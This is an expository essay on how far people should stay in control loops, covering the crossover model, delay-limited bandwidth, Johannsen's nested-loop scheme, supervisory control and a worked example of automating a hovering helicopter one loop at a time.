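# How far should a human stay in the control loop? Nested loops and the bandwidth argument

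## Feedback loops, bandwidth and the speed limit of a human controller

Aircraft, cars and insulin pumps use control loops, which repeatedly measure a quantity, compare it with a target and act to reduce the difference. A person can work inside the loop, set its target from outside, or have no part in it. One proposal, associated with the German systems engineer Gunnar Johannsen, is to automate the fast loops that keep a machine steady and leave people the slower ones that decide where it goes. The main argument for this division is that people need time to see, decide and move, which limits how quickly any loop that includes a person can work. Engineers have been measuring that limit since the 1940s.

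A person adjusting a shower is part of a control loop. The bather feels the water, compares it with the temperature they want (the set point) and turns the tap. In some showers, hot water takes several seconds to arrive through the pipe, so the bather, still cold, turns the tap further, then turns it back too far when the water becomes scalding, and ends up cold again. Turning the tap less for each degree of error stops the temperature swinging, but the water takes longer to reach the set point. Engineers call the amount of correction per unit of error the gain.

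### Loops inside loops

Vehicles usually have several loops, one inside another. In an airliner on a planned route, the outermost loop compares the aircraft's position with the planned track and produces a target heading. A second loop compares this with the current heading and produces a target bank angle. A third turns the error in bank angle into a deflection of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. The innermost loop moves the ailerons to that deflection and holds them there against the airflow. The output of each slower loop is the set point of the faster one inside it.

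Human pilots build the same structure in their heads when they fly by hand. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, found that pilots prefer to watch quantities that spare them mental work. To hold a heading smoothly, for instance, a pilot can watch the bank angle, which is easier to see than the rate of heading change and carries much the same information. The pilot therefore controls heading by controlling bank.

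### How engineers measure the speed of a loop

Suppose someone elsewhere in the house keeps opening and closing another tap. The bather can compensate if this happens every ten minutes, but if it happens every two seconds they can't, and will probably do better to leave their own tap alone. Bandwidth is the highest frequency of change that a controller or loop can usefully follow. It is usually defined as the frequency where the output's swing has fallen to about 71 percent of the input's, a drop of 3 decibels. Control engineers measure frequency in radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, so 1 rad/s means one cycle every 6.3 seconds.

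The crossover frequency is often easier to work with than the bandwidth. If you cut the loop open and send an oscillating error once around it, through controller and machine, a slow oscillation comes back larger and a fast one comes back smaller. At the crossover frequency it comes back the same size, meaning the open-loop gain is one. Feedback suppresses errors well below this frequency and has almost no effect on those far above it. McRuer and Krendel showed that, for the kind of loop people form, crossover frequency and bandwidth are nearly equal as long as the delay is short compared with the loop's own timescale. Otherwise the crossover frequency is lower, so it is a conservative estimate of the bandwidth.

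Delay limits how high a designer can set the crossover frequency. The effective delay is the time from a change in the machine to the controller's corrective action. A delay of 0.3 seconds hardly matters to a swing that lasts a minute, but it is half of a swing that lasts 0.6 seconds, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the error. Half a cycle is 180 degrees of phase lag. If the total lag around the loop reaches 180 degrees at the crossover frequency, the loop sustains its own oscillation. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate at that frequency before this happens. Designers commonly ask for about 45 degrees.

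### McRuer's crossover model

Before the Second World War, the British researchers W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan judged the mathematics of including a pilot in such equations "almost impossible", because a pilot who followed one set of laws in one machine would unconsciously change them in the next. During the war, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured gunners steering a power-driven gun and separated their behaviour into a regular part, which ordinary control theory could describe, and a noisy remainder. The American engineer Duane McRuer and others then spent two decades on the regular part and found that the adaptation Crowley and Skan had described follows a simple rule.

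In the basic experiment, a person watches a screen that shows only the error between a target and the machine's output, and uses a stiff stick to keep the error at zero. The target moves in a random-looking way so that nobody can anticipate it. McRuer and Krendel demonstrated this with a professional instructor pilot. When the stick set the *rate* at which the output moved, the pilot's stick movements looked like a scaled copy of the error trace, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick set the output's *acceleration*, as in turning a spacecraft with no damping, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. A second, less practised subject used a stick that set the output's *position* directly, and this person's movements followed the accumulated error with a delay of about 0.18 seconds.

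The people in these trials supplied whatever the machine lacked. Multiply the person's response by the machine's, and near the crossover frequency the product comes out in nearly the same form each time:

human × machine ≈ (ωc / s) · e^(−τs)

Here ωc is the crossover frequency and τ the effective delay. Dividing by s means integrating, or adding up over time, and multiplying by e^(−τs) delays a signal by τ seconds without otherwise changing it. This equation, called the crossover model, describes the person and the machine together, and one cannot extract from it a fixed "human" part that would carry over to another machine. People also adapt their gain. If an experimenter makes the stick twice as sensitive, the person soon moves it half as much, and the crossover frequency stays the same.

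When adapting means responding to the rate of change of an error rather than to the error itself, the response takes longer and pilots rate the machine as worse to fly. In data averaged over several people, McRuer and Krendel give a crossover frequency of 4.75 rad/s and a delay of 0.18 seconds for rate control, against 3.25 rad/s and 0.33 seconds for acceleration control. Other sources give similar or somewhat longer delays. *Manual Control I*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives 0.15 to 0.3 seconds for position and rate control and 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for acceleration control. *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* (Morasso, Nomura and colleagues, 2019) uses about 0.23 seconds for the sensory delay in balancing a stick. The model is still used today, and *Embodied Supervision* (2024) runs its simulations with a crossover frequency of 4.3 rad/s and a delay of 0.14 seconds.

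The laboratory figures are close to the best that people can do. The subjects were practised and highly motivated, and they gave the task their whole attention in comfortable surroundings. McRuer and Krendel report that pilots who have to move their eyes between several instruments respond with lower gain and more noise on each.

### Working out the limit

The crossover model makes the speed limit a matter of short arithmetic. Integration always puts the output a quarter of a cycle behind the input, so it uses up 90 of the 180 degrees available. The delay and the phase margin have to share the other 90:

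phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × τ × ωc

The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 45 degrees, the crossover frequency can be at most about 2.6 rad/s, or 0.4 Hz, which is one cycle every 2.4 seconds. In general, with a 45-degree margin, a cycle at the crossover frequency lasts eight times the delay. With no margin, it lasts four times the delay, and the loop oscillates indefinitely.

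The measured values fit this picture, though people do not keep to the textbook margin. McRuer and Krendel's figures imply a margin of about 41 degrees for rate control and about 29 for acceleration control, so subjects given the harder machine gave up stability to keep some speed. The subjects' traces show this loss of stability as a nearly regular wobble in the output that was not in the target.

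McRuer and Krendel derive an approximation, the "one-third law", for how much error remains at a given crossover frequency. The mean squared error, as a fraction of the mean squared disturbance, is one third of the square of the disturbance's bandwidth divided by the crossover frequency. By this approximation, a person with a crossover of 2.6 rad/s can cut disturbances of up to 0.5 rad/s to about 11 percent of their root-mean-square size. The benefit shrinks as the disturbances get faster, and when their bandwidth reaches around 0.8 of the attainable crossover frequency, people turn their own gain down. This is sensible, because a vigorous response to disturbances that fast makes the error larger, and in the idealised calculation doing nothing gives the smallest error.

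If a supervisor in the loop takes 10 seconds to notice a change on a display, think about it and issue an instruction, the same 45-degree margin allows a crossover frequency of about 0.08 rad/s, or one cycle about every 80 seconds. To reach the 11 percent of the previous example, the disturbances would have to be slower than about one cycle in seven minutes. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the 10 seconds is assumed rather than measured in a tracking experiment, and a supervisor who thinks and then acts does not behave much like a smooth linear controller. But the calculation depends only on the length of the delay, whatever its cause.

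For the same reason, a delay in the equipment lowers the attainable crossover as much as an equal delay in the person. Turner, Wiederman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The impact of varying cursor latency on visuomotor tracking* that sensing, transmission, processing and display can each add delay. If together they add 0.2 seconds to a person's 0.3, the attainable crossover falls from 2.6 to about 1.6 rad/s.

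### Bits per second are something else

In communications, "bandwidth" often means the amount of information a channel can carry. Humans have a limit of this kind too, and it is easy to confuse with the one above. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits per second. The figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls the figure contested and cites a rate of about 39 bits per second for speech. The rate also may not be constant. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) separated the information in people's tracking movements into a predictive part and an error-correcting part, and found that the error-correcting part grew with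 the difficulty of the task.

An emergency stop button carries one bit, and its value lies entirely in how soon someone presses it. A flight plan carries thousands, and may take an hour to write without harm to anyone. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, show how the two limits combine. Their subjects steered a cursor along a winding trail on a screen with a gaming wheel, modelled on mountain biking, while the experimenters added delay, made the wheel's effect coarser, or did both. In the accompanying model the error is the sum of two terms:

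error = max(0, T) + 1 / (2^R − 1)

T is the net delay and R is the number of bits the controller can send per time step. The second term is 1 at one bit per step and about 0.03 at five bits. Sending more bits does not reduce the first term. The averages from four subjects followed the predicted pattern, which is encouraging for such a simple model, but this is a small test of it. Delay is therefore the limit that matters when deciding who should control a fast loop, and a richer display or faster command entry helps only to the extent that it shortens the delay.

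### Why nested loops need different speeds

Nakahira and colleagues also used the trail experiment to study how a slow controller and a fast one work together in the same body. A motor in the wheel simulated bumps, which people counter largely by reflex, while the trail's bends required planning by eye. With both present, the error rose and fell roughly with the sum of the errors from bumps alone and bends alone (a correlation of 0.57), so it seems reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat reflex and planning as separate layers. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) examines the same case and finds that, in the simplified model, the best possible arrangement is accurate but delayed planning on top of fast but crude feedback.

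In control engineering, a plainer reason for nesting loops is that lags add up. The angle of a car's steering wheel determines how fast the heading changes, and the heading determines how fast the car moves sideways. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* shows this as a chain of two integrations. Each adds 90 degrees of phase lag, so a driver who steered only in proportion to the car's position error in the lane would reach the 180-degree limit even without any human delay, and would weave from side to side.

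An inner loop that controls the heading removes most of one of those lags. Suppose the inner loop behaves like a first-order lag with a bandwidth of 5 rad/s. Its phase lag is the angle whose tangent is the outer loop's frequency divided by the inner loop's bandwidth. If the outer loop operates at 0.5 rad/s, the phase lag is about 6 degrees instead of 90, so the outer loop can be designed as if the heading simply followed commands. The lag rises to about 27 degrees if the inner loop's bandwidth is only 1 rad/s, and to 45 degrees if both loops run at the same speed.

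Whether 27 degrees of phase lag is too much depends on the other lags in the outer loop. Suppose a person with a one-second delay closes that loop, which adds 29 degrees of lag at 0.5 rad/s. The phase margin is then about 56 degrees with the fast inner loop and about 35 with the slow one. To restore a margin of 45 degrees with the slow inner loop, the person has to reduce the outer loop's bandwidth to roughly 0.4 rad/s, compared with 0.65 rad/s for the fast one. A slow inner loop therefore slows every loop outside it. If a person with a 0.3-second delay has to close the inner loop by hand at 2.6 rad/s, that adds 11 degrees of lag to an outer loop at 0.5 rad/s, and the same person has to find the attention to run the outer loop too.

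McRuer and Krendel order a pilot's loops this way, by bandwidth, with the fastest innermost. They also found that the crossover model still describes the outer loop if the machine and its closed inner loops are treated together as the system the pilot controls. In 1974 they had only three studies with full measurements of this sort. In one of them, one of the two pilots worked the inner loop hard and the outer loop gently, while the other did the reverse. So the order of the loops seems fairly secure, but the exact division of effort between them seems much less certain.

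### Where the model stops

The crossover model is based on a task in which a person steers by reacting only to an error signal, with no view of what comes next. In their review *Manual Control Cybernetics*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) object that hardly anyone steers this way outside a laboratory. They judge that the theory covers exceptional cases of manual control and omits the typical ones. In *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) again describe the model as severely limited for realistic tasks.

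Preview is the most obvious omission. A driver sees a bend before reaching it and can begin to turn in time. Mulder and colleagues analysed tracking with one second of preview and could describe people's behaviour with two responses. The main one was to a point on the target's path typically 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead, and it dealt with the slower changes. The other, which not everybody used, was to a point 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead and helped with quick changes. Acting on advance knowledge is called feedforward, and it can cancel the human delay altogether. The model of Nakahira and colleagues subtracts the warning time from the delay, so a bend seen early enough adds nothing to the first term of the error.

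Learned patterns have a similar effect. Mulder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed targets made up of two, three or four sine waves. When the waves were harmonically related, which made the pattern easier to pick up, they responded more strongly and with a delay close to zero. A purely reactive controller would have done equally well whether or not the waves were related.

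These findings weaken the speed limit less than the reviewers' language might suggest, because preview and practice help only with what a person can foresee. When there is a gust, a pothole or a failed sensor, the correction still has to wait for the full delay. The calculation above is best read as a limit on dealing with surprises, not as a prediction of how well a practised driver follows a familiar road.

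People may not control continuously at all. Van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues had earlier shown that balancing a virtual pendulum with a joystick does not require continuous control. Their 2013 paper, *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, asks whether people act in separate bursts, with a dead time of around 0.2 seconds after each. The MIT slides give a practical maximum of two corrections per second. If people do act this way, a disturbance that arrives just after one correction goes uncorrected until the next, so a single figure for the delay leaves out a good deal of variation. But the body also has fast loops that work without vision. Mulder and colleagues note that muscles and reflexes resist a force on a steering wheel before the driver could see any change in the car's path, so the driver's arms act as an inner loop.

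The measured delays and crossover frequencies belong to people who have settled into a task whose rules stay the same. The gap that matters most for automation is how people respond when the rules change. In one data set that Mulder and colleagues present, the machine shifted partway through from something like rate control to something like acceleration control. The subjects adapted in the expected direction, relying less on the error and more on its rate of change, but they lagged behind the ideal adjustment and varied considerably from run to run. Mulder and colleagues remark that the ability to adapt is "often the only reason humans are kept in the control loop", but it is the part of human control that the theory describes worst. They list the moment when an automatic system hands control back to a person among the situations the theory does not yet cover.

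## Johannsen's nested loops and the criteria for keeping the human in

The speed limit excludes people from some loops but doesn't determine what they should do in the others. Gunnar Johannsen worked on both parts of this problem for more than thirty years. *From Muscles to Music*, a collection of essays for his sixtieth birthday (Borys and Wittenberg, 2003), traces his path from a Berlin doctorate in flight guidance and manual control to a laboratory for human-machine systems at the University of Kassel. The rule that machines should handle fast loops and people slow ones draws on three ideas in his writings: a hierarchy of human activities, a definition of supervisory control, and a division of work between people and automation. Combining them into one rule is a reconstruction, and they don't all rest on the same argument.

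### The loops of a car

Designers in the 1970s complained that models of human control explained only laboratory tasks invented by researchers. Johannsen and Rouse responded in *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior in Complex Man-Machine Systems* by analysing a whole everyday task, a drive across town. Each wrote down in detail what he would do on an imagined trip from Johannsen's house to Rouse's, and they merged the two accounts. They sorted the activities into six levels, from lowest to highest: reaching, twisting and listening; steering, accelerating and braking; looking around and estimating; updating and evaluating; planning; and reflecting and daydreaming. Events normally occur more often at the lower levels than at the higher ones, so each level has its own time scale.

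Two engineers' account of one imagined journey is weak evidence. Written accounts also favour what people can put into words, which may be why so much of this one is about plans. It is a useful list of what drivers do, but it can't show how fast they do it.

Johannsen and Rouse also describe a model that splits steering into stabilisation, which corrects the car's deviations, and guidance, which anticipates the course of the road. The table below extends this split inward and outward. Its time scales are rough estimates, since they gave none in seconds.

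| Loop | What it controls | Rough time scale | Who usually closes it | What a person loses by leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering gear | Angle of the front wheels | Under half a second | Power steering and the driver's arms | The feel of the road |
| Stabilisation | Heading and position in the lane | 1 to 5 seconds | Driver or lane-keeping system | Practice at correcting a swerve |
| Guidance | Path and speed through the next bend or junction | 5 to 30 seconds | Driver | An up-to-date picture of the traffic |
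| Route | Choice of roads | Minutes | Driver or navigation software | Knowledge of the way |
| Journey | Destination and time of arrival | Hours | Driver or passengers | The choice of what the trip is for |

Each step outward leaves the person with fewer commands to give and more time for each. By the rule of eight times the delay, someone who needs five seconds to look up, understand and act needs a cycle of about 40 seconds, which is too slow for keeping a lane but fast enough for choosing a route. But the person then depends on whatever closes the inner loops. A driver who only sets the destination can't correct a steering fault by changing the destination.

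The phrase "in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies which loop. Engstrom (2017), in *What does it mean to be in the loop?*, asks whether the operational, tactical and strategic parts of driving each have their own loop, and whether being in one requires any steering or braking. A taxi passenger is in the table's outermost loop but almost none of the others.

A reference architecture for unmanned vehicles from NIST, the US standards institute, gives such levels different planning horizons: 50 seconds for a single vehicle, 10 minutes for a section of vehicles, 2 hours for a platoon and 24 hours for a battalion. Each horizon is 12 times as long as the one below it. Planning horizons are different from bandwidths, but if the bandwidths also differed by a factor of 12 from one level to the next, each inner loop would add only about 5 degrees of lag to the loop outside it.

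Steering is more complicated than the table suggests. In the model that Johannsen and Rouse describe, guidance turns the wheel ahead of a bend while stabilisation corrects errors, so the two work in parallel rather than guidance passing a target to stabilisation. Johannsen and Rouse consider the crossover model suitable mostly for the inner loops, because it assumes a random-looking input and the course of a street doesn't look random. If a designer automates stabilisation alone, the system must still accommodate the driver's anticipatory steering, and a badly designed inner loop will counteract that steering as if it were a gust of wind.

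Johannsen and Rouse also doubted that drivers try to correct every deviation from the middle of the lane. They suggested that a driver keeps the car inside a "target tube", a permitted range bounded by the edges of the lane, and does nothing while the car stays within a narrower tube inside it. The width of the tube affects who can close the loop because it determines how soon a correction is needed. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second, it reaches the edge in about four seconds. In a 2.5-metre lane through roadworks, it takes less than two, although the car's dynamics are the same. A designer can therefore accommodate a slow controller by widening the tolerance as well as by stabilising the machine.

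### Supervising instead of steering

In 1976 Johannsen and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, edited the papers from a symposium in Berchtesgaden, in southern Germany, on people who watch over automatic systems. In *Monitoring Behavior and Supervisory Control*, they define supervisory control as a person's control of a computer that is controlling a dynamic system. The computer normally works continuously or at high data rates, through sensors and motors. The person signals or reprograms it intermittently, or at a much slower pace, and decides the goals of the whole system. This is close to the rule about inner and outer loops, but Sheridan and Johannsen were describing systems that already existed and don't argue there that engineers should build them this way.

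Sheridan's (1976) chapter, *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control*, describes a person who divides their attention among several displays and occasionally sends the computer a new program. This supervisor can do more than a strict outer loop, which changes only the inner loop's set point. By reprogramming the computer, the supervisor can also change how it tracks the set point. For example, a pilot might switch the autopilot to a mode that gives a smoother ride but holds the altitude less tightly.

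Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five parts: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Simulated man-machine systems as computer-aided information transfer and self-learning tools*, a paper for the United Nations University from the early 1990s, Johannsen classes monitoring and intervening as control, and planning and teaching as problem solving. An airline crew plans by choosing a route and teaches by entering it into the flight computer. The crew then monitors the flight for departures from the plan and intervenes by correcting the automation or switching it off. Learning covers what the crew remembers for the next flight. Most of these tasks can wait for minutes, but the crew may have to intervene within seconds.

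Moray, working at MIT, described in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (1980) how much the supervisor's job changes when something fails. In normal operation, the supervisor knows the set points and the tolerable errors, scans the displays for a value that is out of range, and has very little else to do. Once the supervisor finds a fault, they have to become an active controller again, which in an aircraft can mean flying by stick and throttle. What they noticed while only monitoring now has to be enough to act on. Engineers had defined this job before anyone had properly measured how well people do it. Moray said that there was very little direct research on supervisory control and that he was mostly extrapolating from other experiments.

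Moving outward also separates people physically from the machine. Borys and Wittenberg describe factory workers who left manually controlled machines for distant control rooms. The workers escaped the dirt, heat and danger but lost the sounds, vibrations and smells of the process. Borys and Wittenberg hoped that multimedia displays and even music might restore some of this contact.

### What Johannsen left to people

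In the United Nations University paper, Johannsen divides the work by the kind of understanding it requires, with no mention of bandwidth. He distinguishes three levels of behaviour and three phases of handling information. In slightly simplified wording, they give this grid:

| Level | Recognising | Planning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Detecting signals and alarms, estimating the machine's state | A fixed link from what the controller recognises to what it does | Stereotyped automatic control |
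| Context | Matching patterns, analysing a series of observations | Choosing a known script | Applying rules tied to symptoms |
| Structure | Identifying the situation and the system | Making or adapting a plan | Applying rules based on how the system's parts connect |

Automation mainly covers the whole state level and at least some of the recognising at the context and structure levels. People are better at planning and acting at those two levels, and Johannsen considers them indispensable when an unforeseen situation calls for a new plan.

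Johannsen's example is an airliner whose engines failed close to the ground near Stockholm. The pilots had very little time to pick a field just behind a forest and land in it, and everyone on board survived. He places the choice of where to glide at the level of structure. He thinks much of the flying probably followed scripts that the pilots had built up in simulators.

The Stockholm pilots' success doesn't show that people are generally good at this. Johannsen himself attributes the final phase of the Chernobyl accident to operators who, under extreme time pressure, chose a wrong skilled reaction when they needed to reason about the plant. Time pressure thus damages reasoning, the ability for which he wants to keep people in the system. The two cases are compatible if, as Johannsen suggests, training had left the pilots with little to work out from scratch.

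This division of work resembles the bandwidth rule, because signals usually change quickly and plans slowly. But it depends on how people compare with machines, and machines improve. The human body imposes a delay of a few tenths of a second, which will continue to exclude people from fast loops. The claim that people plan better was about the automation of the early 1990s, and Johannsen didn't present it as permanent. He wrote that in principle either people or computers could do both the controlling and the problem solving, that new information technology could already handle part of the higher functions, and that designers could let the allocation of tasks change during operation. The case for taking people out of the fast loops is therefore much more secure than the case for keeping them in the slow ones.

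### Putting a pilot into a rocket

Engineers had faced the same choice in rocketry a decade earlier. Early aircraft needed a pilot for stability, and the pilot became more of a manager as autopilots took over that task. Missiles began with nobody in the loop, and by the 1960s designers were removing some of the automation so that people could take part. Smith (1967) set out a procedure for deciding how to include them in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a handbook for NASA.

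The engineer first writes down the equations of motion for the rocket without a pilot, including the bending of the structure and the sloshing of the fuel, and checks that the automatic control system is stable. The engineer then adds a mathematical model of a pilot, with a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, to one axis of rotation at a time. The rocket's body and engine controls are more or less fixed by then, so the engineer adjusts the gains and filters, which are easy to change. Finally, trained test pilots fly a simulator and rate it from 1 (excellent) to 10 (catastrophic). The designers keep improving the instruments and stability aids until the rating is 3 or better. If a stability aid fails, the rating must still be 6 or better.

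Smith considers two roles for the pilot. In the first, the pilot is in the forward path of the loop and has complete manual control. Smith judges a pilot's ability to keep a booster stable about all three axes this way "marginal at best". The pilot would have to change gain and compensation at several stages of the flight, and differently for roll than for pitch and yaw. Manual control might do as an emergency procedure. In the second, an automatic system is stable by itself, and the pilot can monitor, add to, command or interrupt it. How much the pilot takes part then depends on the mission, because the pilot is no longer needed for stability.

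The second arrangement is essentially the nested scheme, which Smith described nine years before the Berchtesgaden volume. He also warned that a person who takes over a loop may need as long as 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to it. The harm from this delay depends on how quickly deviations grow in the loop. A deviation that doubles every two seconds grows about 180-fold in 15 seconds, while one that doubles every minute grows by about 19 percent.

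His remedy was to have the pilot carry out the control actions in parallel with the automatic system, to stay ready at any moment. This loses much of the benefit of automation, because a pilot who has to make control movements for the whole flight has little more attention to spare than one who is steering.

### Weighing the criteria

Smith admitted that the criteria for a pilot's exact role were unclear and that precedent had often determined the role. Even so, Smith, Moray and Johannsen together give a designer quite a few reasons to consider.

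**Speed and stability** are the easiest criteria to calculate. Moray observed that designers either let processes run slowly or automate the fast ones, perhaps because they sense that people can't control anything with a high bandwidth. He listed exceptions: landing a high-performance aircraft, driving fast in traffic, and the first few seconds of a failure in a nuclear power plant. The pilot and the driver can see the runway or road ahead, which makes up for some of their delay. The plant operator has no such preview, so the plant is probably the worst of the three places for a person. Taking people out of a fast loop makes the response tighter and more consistent. But the system loses a controller that can adjust to a changed machine without being programmed to, although Smith's figures show that the adjustment may come too late.

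Workload is harder to judge, because the fastest loop isn't always the most tiring. Johannsen and Rouse compare practised low-level activity to a compiled program, which runs without interpreting every step afresh. They say such activity may run by itself, so more frequent events don't necessarily require more frequent attention. If they are right, automatic steering frees less attention in an experienced driver than in a beginner. They also argue that people save effort by planning sketchily and leaving the details until they matter. This leaves capacity for more tasks and for unforeseen events, which they call "precisely the reasons why humans are often included in systems", but a designer who gives one person too many loops uses up that capacity.

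**Unforeseen situations** favour keeping a person who has the time and knowledge to make a new plan. A person adds flexibility, but performance varies from one person to the next and gets worse under pressure. The case for keeping a person is weaker if someone can describe the situation in advance. In Smith's example, while a booster passes through the greatest aerodynamic pressure, the automatic system may steer against the buffeting and so increase the load on the structure. Smith suggests that the pilot could take control or bias the steering signals during this period. But he also says that the period comes at a predictable time, and a designer can program the system to steer more gently then.

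**Information** can be a reason to include people even in a completely familiar situation. Passengers may know that one of them is feeling ill, or that arriving late no longer matters, and no sensor measures either. People in the outer loop can use this knowledge to change the target. To do this well, they need displays and time to enter their wishes. Smith gave another reason to include people. He thought they were unique as control elements because they compare the desired state with the state that will follow if nothing changes. Many automatic controllers now make the same comparison using a model of the machine, so looking ahead is no longer a reason in itself to include a person.

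**Responsibility** often decides in practice whether a human stays in the loop. Smith noted that a person on board receives command by convention, even if they are there for another purpose. This gives them authority, the power to have their command carried out when human and machine disagree. Smith argued that command requires enough information to judge the situation and some means of interrupting the automation, and that someone who may have to interrupt a loop must actively monitor it. Since they must be as ready as an essential part of the loop, the designer may as well make them one. Pilots thus acquire functions that an automatic system could have performed efficiently.

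The last step of this reasoning is a mistake, or at least a poor trade-off. A loop that needs a person stops working if that person loses concentration for ten seconds, while an automatic loop with an optional participant carries on. The earlier steps are sound, and they set a demanding standard. A person who has authority but can't see what the system is doing, or can't change it in time, is responsible in name only. Removing that person still leaves the designers' errors in the system, with nobody to catch them during operation. Johannsen cites the psychologist James Reason for the point that operators can sometimes make up for designers' mistakes, and that those mistakes can also turn a critical situation into a catastrophe.

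**Cost** matters whether designers include a pilot or leave one out, and Smith expected cost-effectiveness studies to help settle the pilot's role. A pilot needs instruments, training and protection from vibration, and the extra equipment can change how the rocket bends, which may force the engineers to move its gyroscopes. Leaving the pilot out avoids these costs, but the designers then have to pay for sensors, backups and software to cover failures a pilot might have handled.

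### What speed can't settle

The strongest objection to the nested scheme is that it gives no reason to keep people in the slow loops. Delay limits how fast a loop a person can close, but a machine can close slow loops as well as fast ones. A thermostat, for example, controls a house that takes hours to warm up. Stengel, in *Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, sorts the functions of flight control into reflexive inner-loop actions, procedural functions such as guidance and navigation, and declarative functions such as decision-making and goal planning. This order resembles Johannsen's, but Stengel proposes control systems that perform all three.

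Supporters of the scheme have to answer this with the other criteria. People may belong in the outer loops because the goals are theirs, because they know something the machine doesn't, or because someone has to answer for the result. These are good reasons, but they have little to do with bandwidth and would apply just as well to a fast loop. They also differ in how long they will last. Better sensors and planners may remove people's advantages in information and planning, but the goals will still be theirs.

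Some fast decisions also matter a great deal to people. Whether a car swerves towards a ditch to avoid a pedestrian is a question of values, even if the driver is too slow to answer it. This objection is easier to answer, because people can set the fast loop's limits and priorities slowly and in advance. Sheridan's supervisor can do this by reprogramming the computer, and an engineer can do it by setting the width of a target tube. The designer or a regulator then makes the decision, often instead of the driver.

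Deciding in advance works only for events someone foresaw. In normal flight, choosing where to land is one of the slowest decisions, and crews usually make it before takeoff. Near Stockholm, the pilots had to make it again very quickly. An emergency can make an outer-loop decision urgent, and if it also disables the automation, the same person has to close the inner loops by hand. Johannsen's criteria make a person indispensable at that moment, but the bandwidth argument counts against relying on one. He favoured simulator training in critical events because people can reproduce a practised script much faster than they can make a new plan. For emergencies the crew hasn't practised, the designer has to choose between an automatic system that may follow the wrong plan and a person who may find the right one too late.

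## A hovering helicopter, automated one loop at a time

Hovering over a spot is a convenient test of the nested scheme because engineers can automate one loop after another without changing the task. The pilot can fly unaided, or with a machine holding the helicopter's attitude (its tilt), then also its velocity, then also its position. Differences in accuracy and effort should then come mostly from which loops the pilot still controls.

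### From stick to position

When a pilot pushes the stick forward, the helicopter's nose starts to drop, which tilts the rotor's thrust slightly forward and starts the helicopter moving. In the simplest description, the stick sets an angular acceleration, which integrates into a pitch rate and then a pitch angle. The angle sets a horizontal acceleration, which integrates into a speed and then a distance. Four integrations therefore lie between the pilot's hand and the helicopter's position.

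Suppose the pilot holds a small stick movement that produces a pitch acceleration of 1 degree per second squared. The distance covered grows with the fourth power of time. It is 7 millimetres after one second, 11 centimetres after two and 1.8 metres after four, by which time the nose is 8 degrees down and the helicopter is moving at 1.8 metres per second. A pilot who waits to see movement over the ground reacts much too late. Centring the stick at that point doesn't stop the nose from dropping, because the helicopter is still rotating.

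The four integrations are an approximation. A real helicopter is a little easier to control because the rotor resists rotation, drag slows the aircraft, and forward speed tends to push the nose back up.

Four integrations add 360 degrees of lag, twice the limit for a stable loop. The pilot has to compensate for three of them to leave the single integration of the crossover model. A pilot who watched only the position would have to respond to its jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes, and nobody can judge that by looking at a spot on the ground. But the horizon shows the pitch angle, which is proportional to the horizontal acceleration, and the pitch rate, which is proportional to the jerk. Pilots can therefore close three nested loops, in which the position error sets a desired speed, the speed error sets a desired pitch angle, and the pitch error determines how the pilot moves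 the stick.

| What the automation holds | What the stick sets | Integrations left | What the pilot has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pitch acceleration | 4 | Position, speed, pitch angle and pitch rate |
| Attitude | Pitch angle | 2 | Position and speed |
| Velocity | Speed | 1 | Position |
| Position | The target position | 0 | Whether the target is still the right one |

The table assumes that each automatic loop is much faster than the pilot's. With attitude held, the pilot still has to start slowing down before reaching the spot. With velocity held, the pilot can command a speed proportional to the remaining distance, so the speed falls to zero as the helicopter reaches the spot. This is rate control, which people in the tracking experiments found easier than acceleration control.

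### Fewer loops or faster ones

The bandwidth argument on its own predicts a modest gain. Suppose the pilot adds a delay of 0.3 seconds to every loop and keeps a phase margin of 45 degrees, and that each closed loop behaves like a first-order lag. An unaided pilot who manages 2.6 rad/s in pitch, which is generous, can then control velocity at about 1.2 rad/s and position at about 0.75 rad/s. If a machine holds attitude with a bandwidth of 5 rad/s, the position loop can reach about 0.9 rad/s. If the machine also holds velocity, with a bandwidth of 2 rad/s, the position loop can reach about 1.0 rad/s, which is only about a third faster than without automation.

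But in this calculation the pilot gives full attention to each of three loops at once, which no real pilot can do. So most of the benefit of the later stages should come from leaving the pilot fewer loops to attend to.

Hess and McNally (1986) tested this sequence in *Automation Effects in a Multiloop Manual Control System*, automating attitude, velocity and position in turn for the forward and backward motion of a simulated hovering helicopter. They also tried a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls. They found that simple crossover models could be extended to tasks with several loops, including behaviour that relied on preview or on well-practised movements. The conference version, *Multiloop Manual Control of Dynamic Systems* (1984), also extended a method for describing how people rate a task's difficulty. It treats the loop structure as typical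 of all manual control with several loops. That seems fair for the structure, though in a real hover sideways movement, height and heading also compete for the pilot's attention.

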